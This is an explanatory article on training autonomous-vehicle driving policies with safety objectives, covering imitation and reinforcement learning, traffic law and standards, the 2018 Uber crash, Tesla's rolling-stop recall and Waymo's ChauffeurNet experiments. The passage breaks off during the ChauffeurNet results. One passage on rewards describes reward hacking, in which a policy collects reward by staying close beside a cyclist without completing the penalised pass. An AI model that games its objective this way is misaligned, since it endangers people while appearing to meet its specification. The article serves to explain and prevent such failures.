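# Building safety objectives into the learning algorithms of autonomous vehicles

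## How driving software learns, and what safety by design asks of it

An autonomous vehicle is one that software can drive without a person at the controls, at least on some roads and in some weather. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. Regulators call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system. The engineering society SAE has a common scale for driving automation, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3, a person may look away from the road but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must handle problems inside its domain without a person's help.

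Programmers once wrote most driving behaviour by hand, but much of it now comes from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often many millions of them, until the network's output scores well on some measure. A safety requirement states what the vehicle must or must not do, such as "do not hit anyone", and no learning algorithm can use it in that form. Someone has to turn it into a measure, either by providing examples to copy or by defining a quantity to increase or decrease, and the training will not account for any part of the requirement that the measure leaves out.

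### What a driving policy takes in and puts out

The classic design splits driving into stages. Perception turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The chain repeats several times a second. The driving policy is the part that maps what the vehicle perceives to a planned path, or directly to steering and braking.

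In *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) describe one such policy, a planner called PILOT that they built at the British company Five AI. Its network takes in images that represent the scene and how it is likely to change, plus a few numbers, and outputs a smooth trajectory for the whole planning period.

An end-to-end system replaces the stages with one network that turns sensor readings into driving commands. Iberraken and Adouane (2023), in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, trace the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered from camera images and laser range readings. The chipmaker Nvidia later popularized it with PilotNet, which maps the pixels of one front-facing camera to steering commands. A network this simple cannot be told to turn left at the next junction, so later designs also take a route command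 as input. In 2023 Iberraken and Adouane found that the staged design was still the most used in industry. Tesla and the British firm Wayve, among others, have since built on end-to-end networks.

The choice between a staged system and an end-to-end network matters for safety requirements because a requirement has to refer to something in the system. A staged system has a variable for the distance to a cyclist, and an engineer can write a rule about it. The rule depends on the variable's accuracy, so if perception misses the cyclist, planning can't take the cyclist into account. A pure end-to-end network has no such variable unless its designers make the network produce it.

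### Copying people and learning by trial

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. The recording supplies pairs, each with a situation sᵢ and the action aᵢ that the human took in it, which may be a steering angle or a path over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the average squared gap between the policy's output and the human's action as small as possible:

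L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π(sᵢ; θ) is the policy's output in situation sᵢ, N is the number of pairs, and L is the loss. The formula has no term for safety. The policy learns both caution and bad habits from the people in the recordings, and a 20-centimetre error adds the same loss whether it is towards an empty verge or a cyclist.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no human example. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward at each step. Training adjusts θ to make the expected total as large as possible:

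J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In this formula, r is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ, γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many drives. The reward can now penalize collisions, and the policy can find ways of avoiding them that no driver demonstrated. The policy also has to experience collisions to learn from them, which is the main reason for using a simulator.

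### Why an imitator's small errors grow

Engineers can run an open-loop test of a policy trained by imitation by comparing its output with a recording, which stays the same whatever the policy does. On the road, the policy runs in closed loop, where its actions change what happens next.

If a policy holds its heading one degree off at 50 kilometres an hour, the car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second and is almost a metre out of place after four seconds. Competent drivers are seldom that far out of place, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. The policy has to extrapolate, so its next error is likely to be bigger, and that error takes the car into even less familiar situations.

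A short calculation gives the scale. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in situations like the recorded ones. Suppose also, pessimistically, that after its first error it errs at every later step. A first error at step t has a probability of at most ε and costs at most T − t + 1 errors, so over T steps the expected number of errors is at most

ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

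In an open-loop test, the same policy would make an average of ε·T errors, where ε is the error rate per step and T is the number of steps. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one error per thousand steps, the open-loop average is 0.6 errors, while the closed-loop bound is about 180.

That is a worst case, and real policies usually do better. If the policy can return to familiar situations within k steps, each lapse causes at most k errors and the total stays near ε·T·k. The practical remedy is therefore to teach recovery. In one method, DAgger, the learner drives, an expert supplies the action it would have taken in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to the data. Hawasly and colleagues used DAgger for PILOT in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Their expert was a slow mathematical optimiser, which can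 supply such answers for as long as it is run. Human drivers are poor at this because it is hard for them to say how they would have steered a car they were not steering. Another method is to add artificial mistakes to the training data. Iberraken and Adouane describe ChauffeurNet, a Waymo network whose designers did this with artificially disturbed versions of the expert's driving.

RL largely avoids this problem because the policy trains on situations that its own actions produced. It has a different mismatch, between the simulator and real roads.

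### One requirement, five ways in

Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, the British guide to road law and good practice, drivers should leave a gap of at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour, and more at higher speeds. We write d for the gap in metres. Engineers can build this requirement into driving software that learns at any of five places, and their choice affects how the resulting car behaves.

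Changing the training data is the least mathematical way to build in a safety objective. Engineers can delete recorded overtakes with d below 1.5, collect more of the generous ones, or generate new ones. The examples capture much that the 1.5 threshold leaves out, such as the extra room a considerate driver gives a wobbling child. Curated data makes wide passes likely in scenes that resemble the recordings, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum gap in any scene. Deleting the tight passes also means the policy never sees how drivers get out of them.

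A loss term adds a penalty to the imitation formula, for instance λ·(1.5 − d)² whenever the predicted path comes closer than 1.5 metres, with λ setting the weight. Now the policy can improve on the human it copies, though only by degrees. Suppose the recorded driver passed at 1.1 metres. Training then minimises (d − 1.1)² + λ·(1.5 − d)², and the best compromise is

d = (1.1 + 1.5λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the policy passes at 1.3 metres, and with λ = 9 at 1.46. No finite weight gets it to 1.5. A loss term therefore pushes the policy in the right direction on the training scenes, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet the requirement when other terms pull against it. If the policy is trained on recordings, the training also leaves out how the cyclist would respond to the car, for example by swerving.

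With a reward, the policy does learn from the consequences of its driving, at least the simulated ones. Training seeks out behaviour that scores well, but whether that behaviour is safe depends on how well someone set the penalties. Suppose the policy loses 1 point for each second of delay and 5 for each close pass. Waiting eight seconds behind the cyclist loses 8 points, so the policy with the highest reward squeezes past. If the penalty for a close pass is raised to 1,000, the vehicle may never overtake anybody. And if the code applies the penalty only when a pass is complete, a car that stays close beside the cyclist without finishing the pass loses no points for it. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

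In constrained learning, the policy maximises reward subject to a limit, such as close passes in no more than one overtake per thousand, and it cannot exceed that limit to save time. Because the limit applies to the average, it does not determine which overtakes will be close passes or how close they will be. A stricter constraint requires d ≥ 1.5 at every step, but this may be impossible to meet. When a rider swerves while a lorry approaches in the other lane, there may be no action that satisfies every constraint, and the software must still do something. Designers commonly allow the software to violate the constraint in exchange for a very large penalty, which means that safety is again weighed against other goals in the most dangerous situations.

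The last method is the runtime check, a component separate from the policy that accepts, corrects or replaces its plan while the vehicle is driving. Mobileye's safe-distance formula is a well-known basis for one. The check measures d along the planned path and, if the gap is too small, shifts the path or slows the car. Unlike any training method, it covers every plan the policy produces, including the most unusual. It cannot protect a cyclist whom the sensors missed, and it does not change how the policy makes its plans.

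PILOT combines several of these. Its expert was an optimiser that treats collisions and road edges as hard constraints, and progress and smoothness as soft ones. The optimiser was too slow for fast traffic, so the Five AI team trained a network to imitate it. The network copies the optimiser's behaviour but does not enforce its constraints, so the team added a lighter optimiser after the network to correct each plan as the car drives. Hawasly and colleagues acknowledge that even this does not guarantee that every specification is met at all times, because the second optimiser may fail to find a solution in the time available.

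### What safety by design means

Safety by design means reducing hazards through the choices made in creating a system, including its training objective, instead of relying only on later tests and fixes. Engineers in older industries worked on this idea long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. Safety engineers commonly sort these design choices into four kinds, all of which have examples in road vehicles.

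Inherently safe design removes a hazard or reduces it at the source. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), for example, limits automated valet parking to 30 kilometres an hour. A car at that speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy it would have at 60, whatever its software does. Safety margins keep the system some distance from the point of harm. If perception can misplace a cyclist by 20 centimetres, a planner that must leave 1.5 metres should aim for 1.7. Safe failure means that a breakdown ends in a tolerable state. China's standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises vehicle-regulation documents, it requires a Level 3 system to aim for a safe stop at the roadside if the user fails to take over, or at least in its lane if a severe failure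 makes the roadside unsafe. Procedural safeguards are the people and routines around the machine. The European valet-parking rules, for example, require an operating manual with named roles and plans for unexpected incidents.

A training objective does not fit neatly into this scheme. A penalty for close passes acts like a soft safety margin. It moves typical behaviour away from danger, but the hazard remains because the network can still output a close pass, and its behaviour in rare cases is uncertain. Limiting which outputs can reach the wheels, for example with a speed cap, comes closer to inherent safety. Calling a learned driver "safe by design" because of its reward function alone is a loose use of the phrase.

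Hawasly and colleagues argue that it is better to put safety specifications into a planner at design time than to try to validate one that never contained them. The mileage needed for testing supports their view. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American figure for human drivers, therefore takes about 300 million miles without a death. In practice, only a fleet already on public roads covers that distance. Retraining also means repeating much of the work. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system in a regulated safety role as a new version, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and assess again.

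Vehicles designed for safety still need testing. Designers can address only the hazards that someone has thought of, and a learned policy may satisfy its objective in unforeseen ways that only a test or an accident reveals. Hawasly and colleagues also repeat a warning from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson and others that reliability alone does not ensure safety, since every component can work as specified while the whole car does something dangerous. They propose large-scale simulation with realistic perception errors and using the results to improve the design, though they concede that doubts about realism limit simulation too. Neglecting either testing or design soon weakens the other, because tests reveal missing safety requirements that developers must then build into the design.

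### Where the requirements come from

Engineers have to write the safety requirements before the software can be trained on them. They begin with hazard analysis: they go through the vehicle's functions and the situations in which it will operate, identify what could go wrong in each, and judge how severe and how likely the harm would be. For example, they might list passing a cyclist too closely as a hazard, and the corresponding requirement would be to leave enough room.

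Four standards guide this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that crashes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Most of the failures peculiar to learned driving fall under ISO 21448, such as a trained policy that squeezes past a cyclist while all the hardware works correctly. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles. It addresses the training process most directly, with guidance on safety requirements for AI systems and on the data used to develop them. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lets the developer choose the technology.

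Traffic law also supplies requirements, but they are written for people. Hawasly and colleagues point to another part of Rule 163, which tells drivers to return to the left after overtaking "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A human driver understands this at once, but a programmer needs to know how many metres of clearance separate a prompt return from cutting in, and the rule does not give a figure. Rules also have exceptions. British drivers must not normally cross a solid white line on their own side of the road, but they may do so on a clear road to pass a cyclist riding at 10 miles an hour or less. A constraint that omits this exception will keep the car behind the cyclist or make it squeeze past without crossing the line.

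The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a general standard of conduct to the individual rules. It requires ministers to publish the principles by which they will judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires them to frame these principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, as the law firm CMS reported in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government listed the five themes behind the principles in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*: handling the vehicle well, spotting hazards early and responding to them,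 obeying traffic law, dealing properly with other people on the road, and adjusting to the state of the road.

The British legal standard is a careful and competent human driver. Such a driver is better than average, because the average includes people who drive tired or drunk. An imitation learning policy that perfectly copies an unfiltered sample of human driving therefore falls below the standard.

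### What the law demands of a training objective

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two texts with similar technical content. As the legal blog Inside Global Tech explained in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China, is a template that each country may turn into domestic law.

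As of early December 2026, the binding text, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. It is considered adopted and takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, which points to the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put its entry into force about a month after the vote, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group is already seeking a mandate to amend both texts, with final proposals due by January 2029.

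The rules specify required outcomes. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), quotes the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements or mandated technology in that draft. When the forum adopted the rules, Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, called their approach technology neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The standard is again a competent and careful human driver. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises under *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. The European valet-parking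 rules similarly require the car to keep a safe distance at all times but leave the manufacturer to specify that distance.

A rule of this kind influences training indirectly, without specifying the loss function or the reward. Manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system that covers development as well as use, submit a safety case, and monitor their vehicles on the road. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer may well cite its training objective as evidence in the safety case, and an auditor may then ask whether that evidence is sound.

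One other UN text, a draft reference document on AI in vehicle safety systems, also from June 2026, does discuss training. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* covers risks in specification, data, and model architecture and training, but the practices it lists for addressing them are only illustrative. A company could therefore win approval for a policy trained with no safety term if it added a strong runtime check and its evidence held up. It should expect a refusal if its evidence was thin, even with a well-designed reward function.

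## Uber in 2018 and Tesla in 2022: unsafe behaviour that was designed in

A car can behave dangerously even when its software works exactly as designed. Official documents detail two American examples. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona, and in 2022 Tesla recalled a feature that drove its cars through stop signs without stopping.

The faults in these cases can be divided into three kinds. A specification fault is an unsafe instruction from the designers that the software follows correctly. A perception fault is an error in the software's picture of its surroundings, as when it mistakes a person for a car. An organisational fault is a failure in how the company tests, staffs or supervises the system. One test for a specification fault is whether the car would still have done the same thing with perfect perception.

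### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck Elaine Herzberg on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

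| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Software's prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and travelling along the next lane, alternating |
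| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

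The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds because it was approaching a right turn on its planned route, not in response to Herzberg.

### What Uber's engineers had written

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but it detected her when she was about 350 feet away, early enough for the car to stop. The NTSB regarded misclassification as a limitation that developers should expect and plan for, and several of Uber's design choices made its consequences worse.

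The software predicted an object's movement from its class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. If the new class was "other", the software gave the object no goal and predicted that it would stay where it was. If the new class was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software soon predicted that the object would follow its lane. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it would have had evidence that she was crossing, however it classified her.

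Uber's software also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber knew about the hazard and used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its human operators to look out for jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

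The braking rule was a specification fault even by the strictest test, because it applied only after the software had recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a jerk (rate of change of braking) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the second had passed, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

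The jerk limit mattered as well as the delay. At 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Even if it had started braking at once, those limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 miles an hour to about 35. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted later and the same cap on braking, the impact speed would have been about 23 miles an hour, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

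Uber said it had suppressed braking because it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. That is a real danger. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though these figures don't show how often needless braking was to blame. The NTSB accepted that a short pause "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash, because this left fewer safeguards if the operator failed to act.

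### The safeguards that Uber removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. However, in a separate track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

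That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

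The NTSB also found that organisational faults at Uber, namely inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, had contributed to the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the company had reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one in autumn 2017, while competitors such as Cruise used two. Uber had no safety division, and it seldom reviewed footage from the cameras pointing at its operators. Research on automation has long found that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, so an inattentive operator was a foreseeable hazard. Uber's braking rule nevertheless depended on the operator's attention in an emergency.

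### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 miles an hour. By then the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision. It had also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. Each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company had also set up a separate safety department.

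Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new software contained other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one correction. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression. That is encouraging, but Uber was testing at 25 miles an hour, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at up to 45.

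### Tesla's rolling stops

In Tesla's case there was no crash, and perception played a smaller part. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta was a driver-assistance system, which a person had to supervise at all times. In October 2020 Tesla added a function that let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign, without halting. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which it filed on 27 January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, the company listed seven conditions that all had to hold:

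- the owner had enabled the function in the FSD Beta settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour (9 kilometres an hour);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

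If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop; otherwise it continued at 0.1 to 5.6 miles an hour. The function was part of an optional driving profile called Assertive, which also kept a smaller gap to the car in front, as CarExpert reported.

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles. Starting in early February, it disabled the function with an over-the-air software update. Tesla said it knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the function.

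Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. He was replying to a supporter who said the behaviour was deliberate and meant to maximise comfort, The Next Web reported. NHTSA answered that the law forbids selling vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", according to Claims Journal (2022).

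Musk had a reasonable point about the speed, since a car moving at 2 miles an hour can stop almost at once. Some critics of the recall also doubted the rule itself. The 4brad blog post *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* called the regulator's action "a very bad new power", and a reader commented that countries that rely on roundabouts and similar junctions have better safety records than the United States.

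But the fourth and fifth conditions refer to what the car detected. If it missed a cyclist, the conditions still held and the car rolled on. A full stop provides a safety margin against perception faults by giving both the software and other road users more time to notice what they missed. Tesla's function removed that margin whenever the car detected no one at the junction, even if someone was there. There is no evidence that such an error occurred. The recall was based on the specification alone, and better cameras would not have made the car obey the sign. If there was an organisational fault, it was that Tesla's internal review let a function that deliberately broke traffic law reach customers, who had it for 15 months.

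### Why the lesson carries over to learned driving

Uber's specification faults were in rules that engineers wrote by hand, not in a learned objective. The engineers chose the one-second delay, the braking limits and the rule about crosswalks. Tesla's seven conditions were also an explicit list. But anyone who trains a driving policy must make the same trade-offs between false alarms, comfort and harm, and the policy will optimise whatever balance it is given.

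Take the decision to brake hard. Suppose a hazard is real with probability p. Let F be the penalty for braking when there is no hazard, and H the harm that braking prevents when there is one. The policy with the lowest expected penalty brakes when p·H is greater than (1 − p)·F, which means when

p > F/(F + H)

If F is 1 and H is 99, the policy should brake once the probability passes 1 per cent. If H is only 9, it should wait until 10 per cent. A reinforcement learner would tend towards one threshold or the other without anyone writing it down as a rule.

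Training could even reproduce Uber's decision not to brake when braking would only make a crash less severe. Many simple reward functions subtract the same amount for any collision, whatever its speed. Once a crash is certain, braking doesn't reduce that penalty, so with even a small comfort penalty for jerk, not braking earns the higher reward. To prevent this, the designers have to make the collision penalty grow with the speed of the impact.

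A learner could acquire the rolling stop, just as it might learn to squeeze past a cyclist, if its reward function penalises the delay more than the violation. A large collision penalty may not help, because stopping at an empty junction never prevents a collision in a simulator where the policy perceives everything perfectly. The designers would have to simulate perception errors or penalise the missing stop itself heavily enough to outweigh the delay.

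A system trained by imitation learning can pick up an unsafe habit from the drivers in its recordings. Tesla has since moved towards this method. When Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD in 2023, he said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign and that the system learned from videos of human driving, InsideEVs reported. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about the current system's regulatory status in Europe, describes a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla therefore specifies much of the system's behaviour by choosing which recordings count as "high quality and safe".

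Teslas were again reported rolling past stop signs, and exceeding speed limits, soon after the company revived a faster driving profile called Mad Max in October 2025, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with FSD over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). In November 2026, *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported a study that found the system speeding and misidentifying road signs. Misidentifying a sign is a perception fault, but speeding is harder to classify from the outside because the car may have misread the limit or learned to exceed it.

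That ambiguity also makes a learned fault harder to correct. In 2022 Tesla could identify the function, list its conditions and switch it off with one update. When a network has learned the same behaviour from thousands of recordings, there is no separate function to disable. Engineers have to change the data or the training objective and then test whether the behaviour has gone, or add a runtime check that makes the car stop.

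## Two Waymo experiments: adding safety terms to imitation

Researchers at Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, changed both the training data and the objective in two experiments. ChauffeurNet (2018) added safety losses to imitation, and BC-SAC (2022) added a safety reward. Both were research prototypes that predate the system used to train Waymo's current robotaxis, but later teams have kept many of their ideas.

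### Sixty days without a crash

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of continuous expert driving. Taking one example every 0.2 seconds gives about 26 million examples, none of which contains a collision.

This is expected, because sixty days is 1,440 hours, or less than 30,000 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, and there is roughly one police-reported crash for every half a million miles driven on American roads. A company can't ask its drivers to supply the missing examples either. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) notes that nobody wants expert drivers to get into near-collisions or climb kerbs just to show a network how to recover.

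In simulation, the version of ChauffeurNet trained only by imitation handled stop signs, red lights and lane following. On a narrow street with a parked car, it got stuck behind the car or hit it, even when there was room to pass.

### Making collisions by redrawing the scene

ChauffeurNet took in simple pictures of the scene from above instead of camera images. A separate perception system found the objects around the car, and software drew the scene as a stack of these pictures, each 400 pixels square at 20 centimetres a pixel. They showed the lanes, the traffic lights, the speed limits, the intended route, a box for every other road user, and a trail of dots for the car's own recent positions. The network output a path of ten points covering the next two seconds, which a controller turned into steering and acceleration.

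Software can redraw a picture like this from any position, which would have been hard with raw camera footage. The team used this to create perturbed trajectories, which are recorded drives with an artificial error in the middle. They kept the start and end of a recorded stretch, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the three points and discarded any path with bends too tight to drive. Each remaining path was an example of a car steering back after being out of place.

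Some of the new paths ran into another vehicle or off the road. Bansal and his colleagues kept these because they included collisions, which the real examples lacked. They gave each perturbed example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy would not learn to weave.

The trail of past positions caused a different problem. In the recordings, a car close to a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can learn to stop when the car is slowing and ignore the sign. In closed loop, nothing prompts the car to start slowing, so it never stops. The team therefore hid the trail in half of the training examples for every version of the network.

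### Counting forbidden pixels

For each future time step, the network also produced a map B, which gives the probability that the car will cover each pixel. A second map, Obj, has the value 1 wherever another road user was at that moment and 0 everywhere else. The collision loss multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel and averages the result:

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels. The off-road loss has the same form, with a map called Road that is 1 on the road and 0 off it:

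L_onroad = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

Suppose the predicted box overlaps a parked car by a strip one metre long and 40 centimetres wide, or 5 pixels by 2. If B is 0.9 in each of the ten pixels, the sum is 9 and the loss is 9/160,000. Training adjusts the network to reduce that sum, which pushes the predicted box out of the strip.

This version of "do not hit anyone" is easy to optimise, but it leaves out a lot. The loss is zero when the boxes do not overlap, so passing a cyclist at 20 centimetres adds no more loss than passing at 1.5 metres. The loss also does not depend on speed. And because it grows with the area of the overlap, driving over a pedestrian, who fills perhaps nine pixels, adds much less loss than driving deep into the side of a lorry.

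The collision loss also has little effect without the perturbed examples. Early in training, the network's predictions are poor and sometimes overlap other vehicles. Once they lie close to the human path, which never overlaps anything, the loss on real recordings is almost zero and the network learns nothing more from it. Perturbed paths that end in collisions keep the loss above zero, so the network can continue to learn from it.

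If one of those perturbed paths runs through a parked car, the two parts of the objective conflict, because the imitation loss trains the network to copy the path and the collision loss trains it to avoid the path. To reduce this conflict, the team tried halving the weight of the imitation loss throughout. As an alternative, they tried switching it off completely for a random half of the training examples, which they called imitation dropout.

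### Five versions of the network

Bansal and colleagues trained five models to find out which component mattered, and ran each through sets of 20 simulated scenarios. The parked-car set used four locations and five starting speeds. In the curve set, the car began out of position as it approached a bend.

| Model | Training | Passing a parked car | Recovering on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation only | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck | Never |
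| M1 | M0 plus perturbed trajectories | Hit it about half the time | Half the runs |
| M2 | M1 plus collision, off-road and related losses | Hit it about half the time | Half the runs |
| M3 | M2 with the imitation loss halved | Hit it about half the time | All runs |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | Hit it in 10% of runs | All runs |

M2 still hit the parked car about half the time, even though its training included synthetic collisions and a loss that penalised them. In this test, adding a safety term to the objective did not reliably prevent collisions while the imitation loss kept its full weight.

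M3's weight of 0.5 on every example and M4's random weight of 0 or 1, with equal chances, give the same loss on average, so the objective can't explain why M4 did so much better at passing the parked car. The difference must come from how training proceeded, or partly from luck, since there were only 20 scenarios. Bansal and his colleagues did not settle the question and listed alternatives to imitation dropout as future work.

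M4's 10 per cent is two runs out of 20. In the fastest runs the car may not have had time to steer round the obstacle, so the figure is useful for comparing the models but is a poor guide to how often M4 would crash on a real street. M3 did better than M4 in a third set of runs, where the car came up behind a slower one. In the two runs with the largest speed difference, M4 tried to swing round the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road.

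To check what M4 was responding to, the team also ran 20 scenarios with stop signs and again with the signs erased from the picture. They did the same with other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly every time, which suggests it had learned to stop for the sign itself.

### The better driver had the worse score

The team then compared the models' predicted positions with the human driver's on 10,000 recorded examples. M0 had a smaller error than M4 in this open-loop test, even though it had hit parked cars about half the time, so a developer choosing between them by this error would have picked M0.

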